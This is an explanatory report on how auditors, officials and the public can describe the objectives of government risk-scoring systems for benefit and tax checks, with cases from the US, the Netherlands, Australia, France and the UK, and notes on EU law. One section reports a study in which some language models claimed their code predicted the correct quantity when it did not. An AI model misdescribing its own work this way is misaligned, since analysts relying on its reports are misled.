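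An auditor who can run the model can change one input in a file and see whether the score changes. An auditor who also has the training data can delete that input, retrain the model and compare the lists produced by the two versions. These experiments can give different answers. Suppose a model uses a claimant's rent and her housing benefit, which usually rise together. Changing only the rent may change her score a lot, but retraining without it may hardly change the list, because housing benefit contains much the same information. Changing one input at a time can also create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work.

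Neither experiment reveals a bad target. In the health-care study, every model left out race and the three new ones had the same inputs, but the Black share of the highest-risk group still depended heavily on which label the model was trained to predict. An auditor who looked only for suspicious inputs might have found nothing to remove. Changing the label while keeping the inputs is often more informative, but it requires records of the alternative outcome.

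### Read budgets, quotas and staff targets

A unit may check 2,000 files instead of 20,000, or its staff may prefer quick cases, for reasons outside the model's code, such as a budget, a quota for completed checks, a promised amount of savings or the measure managers use to judge their teams. Robodebt's savings target, for example, helps explain why officials reviewed so many files with weak signs of overpayment.

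Liu and colleagues recommend setting out how an organization's resources and activities connect to its goals. They also cite Johnson and Zhang's "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what the organization would do without the model. Johnson and Zhang found that the priority categories for American housing vouchers reflected several values, including local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help. An auditor may not find a single objective in such a system.

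Documents are most convincing when they explain a change. If managers raise the quota in April and staff switch to quicker cases in May, while the model stays the same, the quota is probably part of the effective objective. But some targets and some models have no effect on anyone's work. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received software that recommended programs for jobseekers, but largely ignored it.

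### Different objectives, same list

All these tests face a common limit, which a small invented example can show. An agency has six files and can check four.

| File | Group | Chance of an error | Size of the error | Expected amount | Checked if ranked by chance | Checked if ranked by amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 90% | €1,000 | €900 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Y | 80% | €1,000 | €800 | Yes | Yes |
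| 3 | X | 70% | €1,000 | €700 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Y | 60% | €900 | €540 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Y | 30% | €2,000 | €600 | No | Yes |
| 6 | X | 20% | €1,000 | €200 | No | No |

Only files 4 and 5 distinguish the two objectives. If the agency could check just three files, both objectives would produce the same list. Some objectives can never be told apart this way. For example, ranking by the expected amount always gives the same order as ranking by twice that amount, though here the difference doesn't matter.

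Computer scientists have studied this problem in **inverse reinforcement learning**, which tries to infer a reward function (a formula for how good each action or result is) from behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why behavior doesn't determine the reward. If every action earns the same reward, all behavior is optimal. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is optimal. And quite different reward functions may make the same actions optimal in the situations observed.

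More data of the same kind may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data. It also shows that this is harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. In the example, an auditor doesn't need to know the agency's objective to predict which three files it will check, but does need to know it to predict what happens when the agency hires another official.

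Observing the system under different conditions, such as a budget change, a new kind of claim or a random sample, may therefore reveal cases like files 4 and 5. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing behavior in sufficiently different environments can make an inferred reward useful in new ones, even if that reward isn't fully identified.

It is harder to infer an objective from behavior when the agent can make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behavior as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and may do so badly. They prove that any reward function fits any behavior if the planner can be anything. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because an agent that pursues a goal well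 behaves exactly like one that pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible, and the two explanations are about equally simple. Observing the agent in more situations won't necessarily show which explanation is right either.

An agency that checks many correct files could therefore be trying to find errors but doing it poorly, or it could be pursuing a different goal effectively. Outside evidence about its competence can help distinguish these cases, such as whether staff knew about the mistakes and could have avoided them. The mathematical results also assume a single agent with one reward function, but an agency rarely fits that description. An effective objective can still be useful even if others also fit.

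### What selection rates alone can show

In the table, each objective selects two of the three files in group X and two of the three in group Y. An outsider who knew only these rates could not tell which objective the agency had, or even that the two lists differed.

Selection rates can show that an agency checks one group more often than another, and a gap too large for chance can refute a claim that it picks people at random. They can't show whether group membership is an input, whether the groups make errors at different rates, or whether anyone intended the gap. In the Dutch childcare case, the model selected people of foreign descent about eight times as often as others. That ratio alone is consistent with a search for errors, a search for large benefits, or a rule aimed at foreigners.

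To rule out some of these explanations, the outsider needs error rates by group from a random sample, the amounts and types of error, or, ideally, individual records of who was selected.

### Whether language models notice a wrong target

An analyst might ask a language model to catch a bad target before anyone uses the system. Zhang and Coston's tests, which covered 9,240 responses from 11 models, concern the mistake of ignoring a program's effect on the recorded outcomes. If the program had helped people, a predictive model trained on everyone's records would rate similar people as low-risk, and they might not get the help they need. In the paper's notation, the right target is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the program, but a model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X]. One remedy is to train only on the records of people who were not in the program.

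Without a hint, the newest models did best in the employment task, perhaps because they had seen its well-known dataset in training. The six older models never targeted the right quantity in the child welfare and healthcare tasks.

The models mentioned the mistake more often than they fixed it. Without a hint, the newest models mentioned it in 80% of child welfare responses, but in 57% of the responses they mentioned it and still made it in their code. Most of those responses warned that the code didn't predict what would happen without the program, so an analyst who read the explanation would have known about the problem. In healthcare, only 25 of the 60 responses that mentioned the mistake without fixing it gave such a warning.

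Older models also gave misleading responses more often. When the prompt described how the program affected people, 8.1% of their responses included a claim to predict the right quantity, although the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed it. The newest models did this in 2 of 1,350 responses.

The healthcare task uses cost as a proxy for patients' need, so a response could count as correct and still repeat the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

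## What operators, auditors and public statements should say

The six government cases differ at almost every step from purpose to consequence, so phrases like "fraud detection" or "racist algorithm" rarely describe any of them well. The last column of the table rates the evidence about each system's effective objective, not the system itself.

| Case | Stated purpose | Target variable | Selection rule | Consequence for the person | Trait affected | Evidence |
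|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audits of EITC claimants | Find people who don't qualify for refundable credits | Probably overclaimed credits | Fixed rules and risk scores | Request for documents, often with the refund on hold | Race | Strong but indirect, from random audits |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Prevent mistakes and misuse | Whether an application is incorrect, as judged by officials | Highest scores first, as far as staff allowed | Delay, and sometimes repayment of a whole year's benefit | Nationality, descent, low income, single parenthood | Good, from official inquiries and ministry letters |
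| Dutch student grants | Find students who wrongly claim the larger grant | None, since staff chose three indicators by hand | Risk score, then a manual choice | Home visit, repayment, possible fine | Migration background | Moderate, because DUO never tested the profile |
| Robodebt | Recover overpayments | None | Gap between two sets of records, with a promised number of reviews | A debt, unless the person disproved it | Irregular income | Strong, from documents and testimony |
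| French family benefits | Pay the right amount | Overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months | Highest scores first | Request for documents or an inspector's visit | Low income, single parenthood, nationality | Strong on the target, weaker on how inspectors use the list |
| UK benefit advances | Prevent fraud | Past requests recorded as fraudulent | Scores above a threshold | Advance on hold until a caseworker decides | Age, nationality | Limited, because inputs and labels are secret |

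In four of the cases (the American, British and Australian ones and Dutch childcare benefit), officials could decide against people who didn't reply or couldn't find a document. Such decisions can make a system look more accurate than it is.

Each system had a different main weakness. At the IRS, it was the choice of target. The Dutch childcare model had overly strict labels and a nationality indicator, and a harsh repayment rule made both worse. DUO used indicators that nobody had tested, and Robodebt's officials used a calculation that fails when earnings vary. In France, a fixed threshold in euros and a focus on the very top of the list concentrate checks on poor single parents. DWP has not shown that its model saves enough to justify the checks. Removing a sensitive input would therefore have done little in most of these cases, and only the Dutch childcare model is known to have used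 nationality.

The stakes also differ. A British claimant whose valid request is flagged typically waits one extra day, while a Dutch mother could owe €11,000 over a missing €100.

Good evidence mostly came from people who could force an agency to open its records or whom the agency chose to give access. A royal commission took testimony from Robodebt's managers, Cnaf published its model during a lawsuit, and the IRS gave researchers data from its random audits. Systems that have caused no scandal may be harder to describe accurately because nobody has examined them.

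### Five claims that need different evidence

Public debate often runs together five claims about a system.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | The definition of the target and the instructions for labelling past cases | The agency's analysts or a contractor |
| Whom the system selects | Selection rates by group, with the number of people in each | The agency, though data on traits may be elsewhere or not exist |
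| Why it selects those people | Random audit samples, tests with other targets or inputs, quotas and budgets | The agency and researchers with access |
| What the designers intended | Emails, briefs, minutes, testimony | Officials and ministers, and inquiries that can compel them |
| Whether it is lawful | The facts the legal test requires, and the operator's justification | The parties to a case, regulators and courts |

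Any of these can be true without the others. A Dutch court found DUO's profile discriminatory, although nothing suggests that its designers wanted to target students with a migration background. Robodebt, which used no predictive model, was unlawful.

A system's name is poor evidence of what its model predicts. For example, until DWP explains the labels used to train its model, an auditor should write "DWP describes the model as predicting fraud" rather than "the model predicts fraud".

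Claims about who was selected are the easiest to establish because they require no knowledge of the model. They should give the underlying rates, the year, the comparison group and the stage, since a high score, a flag and a completed check are different events. Evidence that a group was selected more often does not establish that it was selected more often than its errors justify, which is a claim about why it was selected.

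Auditors need to be most careful when explaining why a system made its selections. The statement "The IRS's choices in 2014 fit a search for overclaimed credits better than a search for total unpaid tax" is well supported and includes the alternative the researchers tested. "The IRS programmed its computers to find overclaimed credits" goes further than the evidence, because several programs with different rules produced those audits.

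An unequal result is weak evidence of intent. It is more useful to know what officials knew and when, although continuing to use a system after learning of its errors is not the same as wanting those errors from the start. Even full access to witnesses may not settle the question. For example, the two Australian inquiries disagreed about whether Scott Morrison should have noticed that Cabinet was being misled.

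Legality depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cnaf's ethics group recorded in its November 2025 minutes that the fund must show that its models do not discriminate. So once there is enough evidence to presume discrimination in a European case, "nobody has proved discrimination" is a weak defence. Reporters should also distinguish an equality body's presumption of discrimination from a court judgment.

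### Rewriting common descriptions

Short descriptions tend to get one of the five claims right while encouraging people to infer another.

The IRS can accurately call its audits "race-blind" in the sense that it neither asks for taxpayers' race nor uses it, which rules out a serious form of discrimination. But many people would take the phrase to mean that the IRS audits all racial groups at the same rate. A better description is: "The IRS does not use taxpayers' race to choose audits, but in 2014 it audited Black taxpayers about three to five times as often as other taxpayers." The statement should include the year because the agency has since changed its scoring model.

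IRS managers also said that they select people "based solely on the taxpayers' noncompliance risk". This usefully rules out favouritism and politics, but it would be true of almost any target the selection system might have. A more informative statement would be "Most audits of EITC claimants start from signs that the taxpayer doesn't qualify for the credit", which reveals only what is already public.

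"Detects fraud" is partly true of the French model, since the checks it prompts uncover about a quarter of the fraud cases Cnaf finds. But officials conclude that there was fraud in only 7% of those checks. Cnaf could say: "We use the model to find households that we have probably overpaid by at least €600 over six months or more. Most of the checks it prompts find no fraud." The evidence on the British model supports this statement: "The model flags requests that resemble ones DWP has recorded as fraudulent. Caseworkers refuse flagged requests about three times as often as requests in general."

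The Australian government presented Robodebt as a way to "detect, investigate and deter suspected welfare fraud". Some recipients had hidden earnings, but an accurate letter would have read: "Your employer reported more pay than you declared. If you don't show us what you earned each fortnight, we will spread your annual pay evenly over the year and may charge you a debt." Recipients would then have known to look for their payslips.

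The Dutch childcare model is the best case for the term "racist algorithm". Toeslagen treated every foreign applicant as a higher risk, and many people call institutions that produce such results "racist", whatever their staff's motives. Others hear an accusation of racial hatred, or assume the model had a field for race. Both groups could accept this description: "The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. In 2014 it selected 2.69% of benefit recipients of foreign descent for a check, compared with 0.33% of those of Dutch descent."

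The phrase fits the French model less well, because Cnaf left nationality out. Campaigners there could say that households with one foreign adult accounted for 8% of recipients but 23% of the checks prompted by the 2018 model.

Reporters used the word "bias" for the British model, which is reasonable for older claimants. They could add that the model flags people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and that its flags on the older group are correct just over half as often as its flags on the younger group. For non-UK nationals, "disparity" is safer, because flags on them are correct about as often as flags on UK nationals.

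DWP's assurance that "real people always make the final call" is true of refusals, but a claimant's money is already on hold by the time a caseworker decides. "We hold back a flagged advance until a caseworker has approved or refused it" would describe both the hold and the decision. In October 2026, the department told UK Parliament that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That answer is defensible, but a more informative one would have been: "We use a machine learning model to choose which requests for advances a caseworker checks for possible fraud. The model doesn't send them to our counter-fraud teams."

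### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require some operators to document their systems' objectives. The EU's 2024 AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, and the provider of a system for such a use (the organisation that develops it, which may be the agency itself) must prepare technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this must include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters.

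For a model like Cnaf's, a useful statement of what the system optimizes for would be: "The model estimates the probability that an official would find an overpayment of at least €600 that has lasted at least six months. It does not account for underpayments or intent. Inspectors receive files in order of probability, so a near-certain €700 error comes before a likely €7,000 one." A provider might instead answer "accuracy" or "the detection of irregularities", which would leave out these details.

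Other items in the annex would help a reader check such an answer. Providers must describe how they obtained, selected and labelled their data, how they tested for potentially discriminatory effects, and how accurate the system is for specific groups. They must also explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. An agency that counted unanswered letters as successful audits, as the IRS did, would have to justify that choice.

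But "designed to optimise for" concerns the design, and a system's effective objective also depends on how an agency uses it. Annex IV has no item that expressly covers staff quotas, spending limits or promised savings, so a provider could document its model fully and still leave out the budget that determines who gets checked.

The Act covers systems that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or that help officials grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that flags benefit applications for a fraud check by a caseworker. The Commission considers it high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. It adds that human involvement does not affect whether a use belongs on the list of high-risk uses. So a European agency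 could not avoid these duties by pointing out, as DWP does, that a person makes the decision.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover ordinary tax audit selection. A recital excludes tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the high-risk uses in law enforcement, and the European Commission's draft extends this to compliance checks that aren't punitive. The draft also excludes tax remission from the category of essential benefits. A system used to detect tax crimes could still be high-risk. The boundary may be hard to apply, because a routine audit can end in a prosecution.

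The legal form of a payment therefore matters a great deal. A model for checking Dutch childcare benefit would probably be covered because the payment is a benefit, even though the tax office pays it. A model that searches for unreported business income would not be covered. A European equivalent of the EITC would be a difficult case, since people claim it on a tax return but depend on it like a benefit.

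The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

Agencies might also argue that a simple system isn't AI. In *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025) expect such claims and urge equality bodies to apply the Act's definition whatever technique a system uses. Their reading would make it easier to count a logistic regression like Cnaf's as AI. Hand-written rules like Robodebt's would be harder to count, although they did more harm than any of the trained models.

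A 2026 European Union amendment postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the Act covers Cnaf's model, which dates from January 2026, the fund may have until 2030 to state formally what the model optimises for, though it has already published most of this information.

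Under the same amendment, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through the regulator that supervises the system, if they need it for their work. The public won't automatically see it, but can consult an EU database. The EU AI Act requires providers to enter a system's intended purpose there, along with a "basic and concise description" of its data and "operating logic", which may be too little to reveal the target.

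### What a person can ask for

People who want to know why a system selected them have to rely on data protection law. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good.

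In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in this case, C-203/22, that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

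The invented French mother's score rose from 50% to 74% when she lowered the income on her prefilled forms. Telling her this would explain her score well, but she still wouldn't know that the model looks only for overpayments. A full explanation should therefore include the target as well as the inputs. The words "actually applied" also meant that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it described to the customer.

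A company can't withhold everything by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Austria therefore could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

The ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency will usually reply that an official made the decision. That reply is risky if the official nearly always follows the score. Cnaf's ethics group warned of a "real risk" that judges would treat the fund's scoring as an automated decision even though its inspectors are involved. In countries where the ruling applies, agencies would be wise to prepare explanations now.

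### Algorithm registers

Algorithm registers are public lists in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. They are meant to inform people before a dispute arises. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). Britain introduced a national standard for these records in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require governments to disclose their AI systems, the worst result of any indicator in the index.

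The Dutch register is incomplete, although it is meant to be the inventory of all government algorithms that the index describes. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, surveyed 70 public bodies about their AI systems. It found that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the register, according to members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. The register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, and departments had promised to add their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year.

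Registration has depended largely on such promises. In a June memo, the Dutch government (2025) argued that a legal duty would slow the process, take a lot of time and money, and require costly supervision. The cost is a fair concern, but without supervision nobody is responsible for finding missing entries. The systems that people most need to know about may also be the most likely to be missing.

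Even a complete register could contain poor entries, and there is less evidence about the quality of entries than about their number. One discouraging example from Britain is DWP's record for its advances model, which appeared more than three years after the model went live and doesn't explain how DWP decides which past requests count as fraudulent. A good entry would let an outsider state what the model predicts and whom the system selects, the first two of the five claims. The DWP record doesn't fully explain what the model predicts, though the separate fairness assessment partly explains whom the system selects.

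### Whether disclosure helps cheats

Agencies usually defend secrecy by saying that people could use the details to avoid checks. The IRS and DWP still rely on this argument, as Cnaf did for its 2018 model. The Dutch government has a separate category for algorithms that qualify for an exception from publication, according to the Tweede Kamer (2025).

The argument is strongest for inputs that people can easily change. Cnaf has disclosed that a household's score rises if the household lowers the income on its prefilled forms by more than €150 a month on average, on at least two forms. A cheat now knows he could hide €140 a month without raising his score this way. Assuming, for illustration, that his benefit falls by 40 cents for every euro he earns, he would gain €56 a month, or €672 a year. That is a real loss to the fund, but the threshold also discourages him from hiding his whole salary,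 which would gain him much more.

Apart from some cutoffs and weights, the details of a system are much less useful to someone trying to avoid a check. He can't easily change his children's ages, even if he knows the system uses them. Knowing how a label is defined, or that flags on older people are often wrong, won't help him either. The case for secrecy therefore covers those cutoffs and weights, but not the target, the error rates or the results by group. An agency can show the sensitive details to an auditor or a judge, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets. It can also check some people at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check by keeping their score low.

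Secrecy also harms honest people. Robodebt's recipients would have been better off knowing about averaging before they confirmed an annual figure. Some "gaming" is behaviour an agency should want, such as reporting a change in working hours promptly because late reports lead to checks.

Cnaf's decision to publish its weights could provide better evidence on whether disclosure helps cheats. If it does, later random samples should contain more large overpayments than the 18% Cnaf found before, especially among households just below the published thresholds. The prefilled forms complicate the comparison because they have changed which errors people make.

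Cnaf's ethics group worried that publishing figures on single parents' errors could revive the suspicion they faced between 1985 and 2010, when critics accused recipients of a former single-parent allowance of hiding jobs or partners. The worry is reasonable, because a headline could report that 31% of single parents' files contained a large, lasting overpayment and leave out the 69% that did not. The group still recommended broad publication, in language that recipients can understand. It also wanted Cnaf to explain that it checks people more because it supports them more. That is only part of the explanation, since the choice of target also affects who gets checked.
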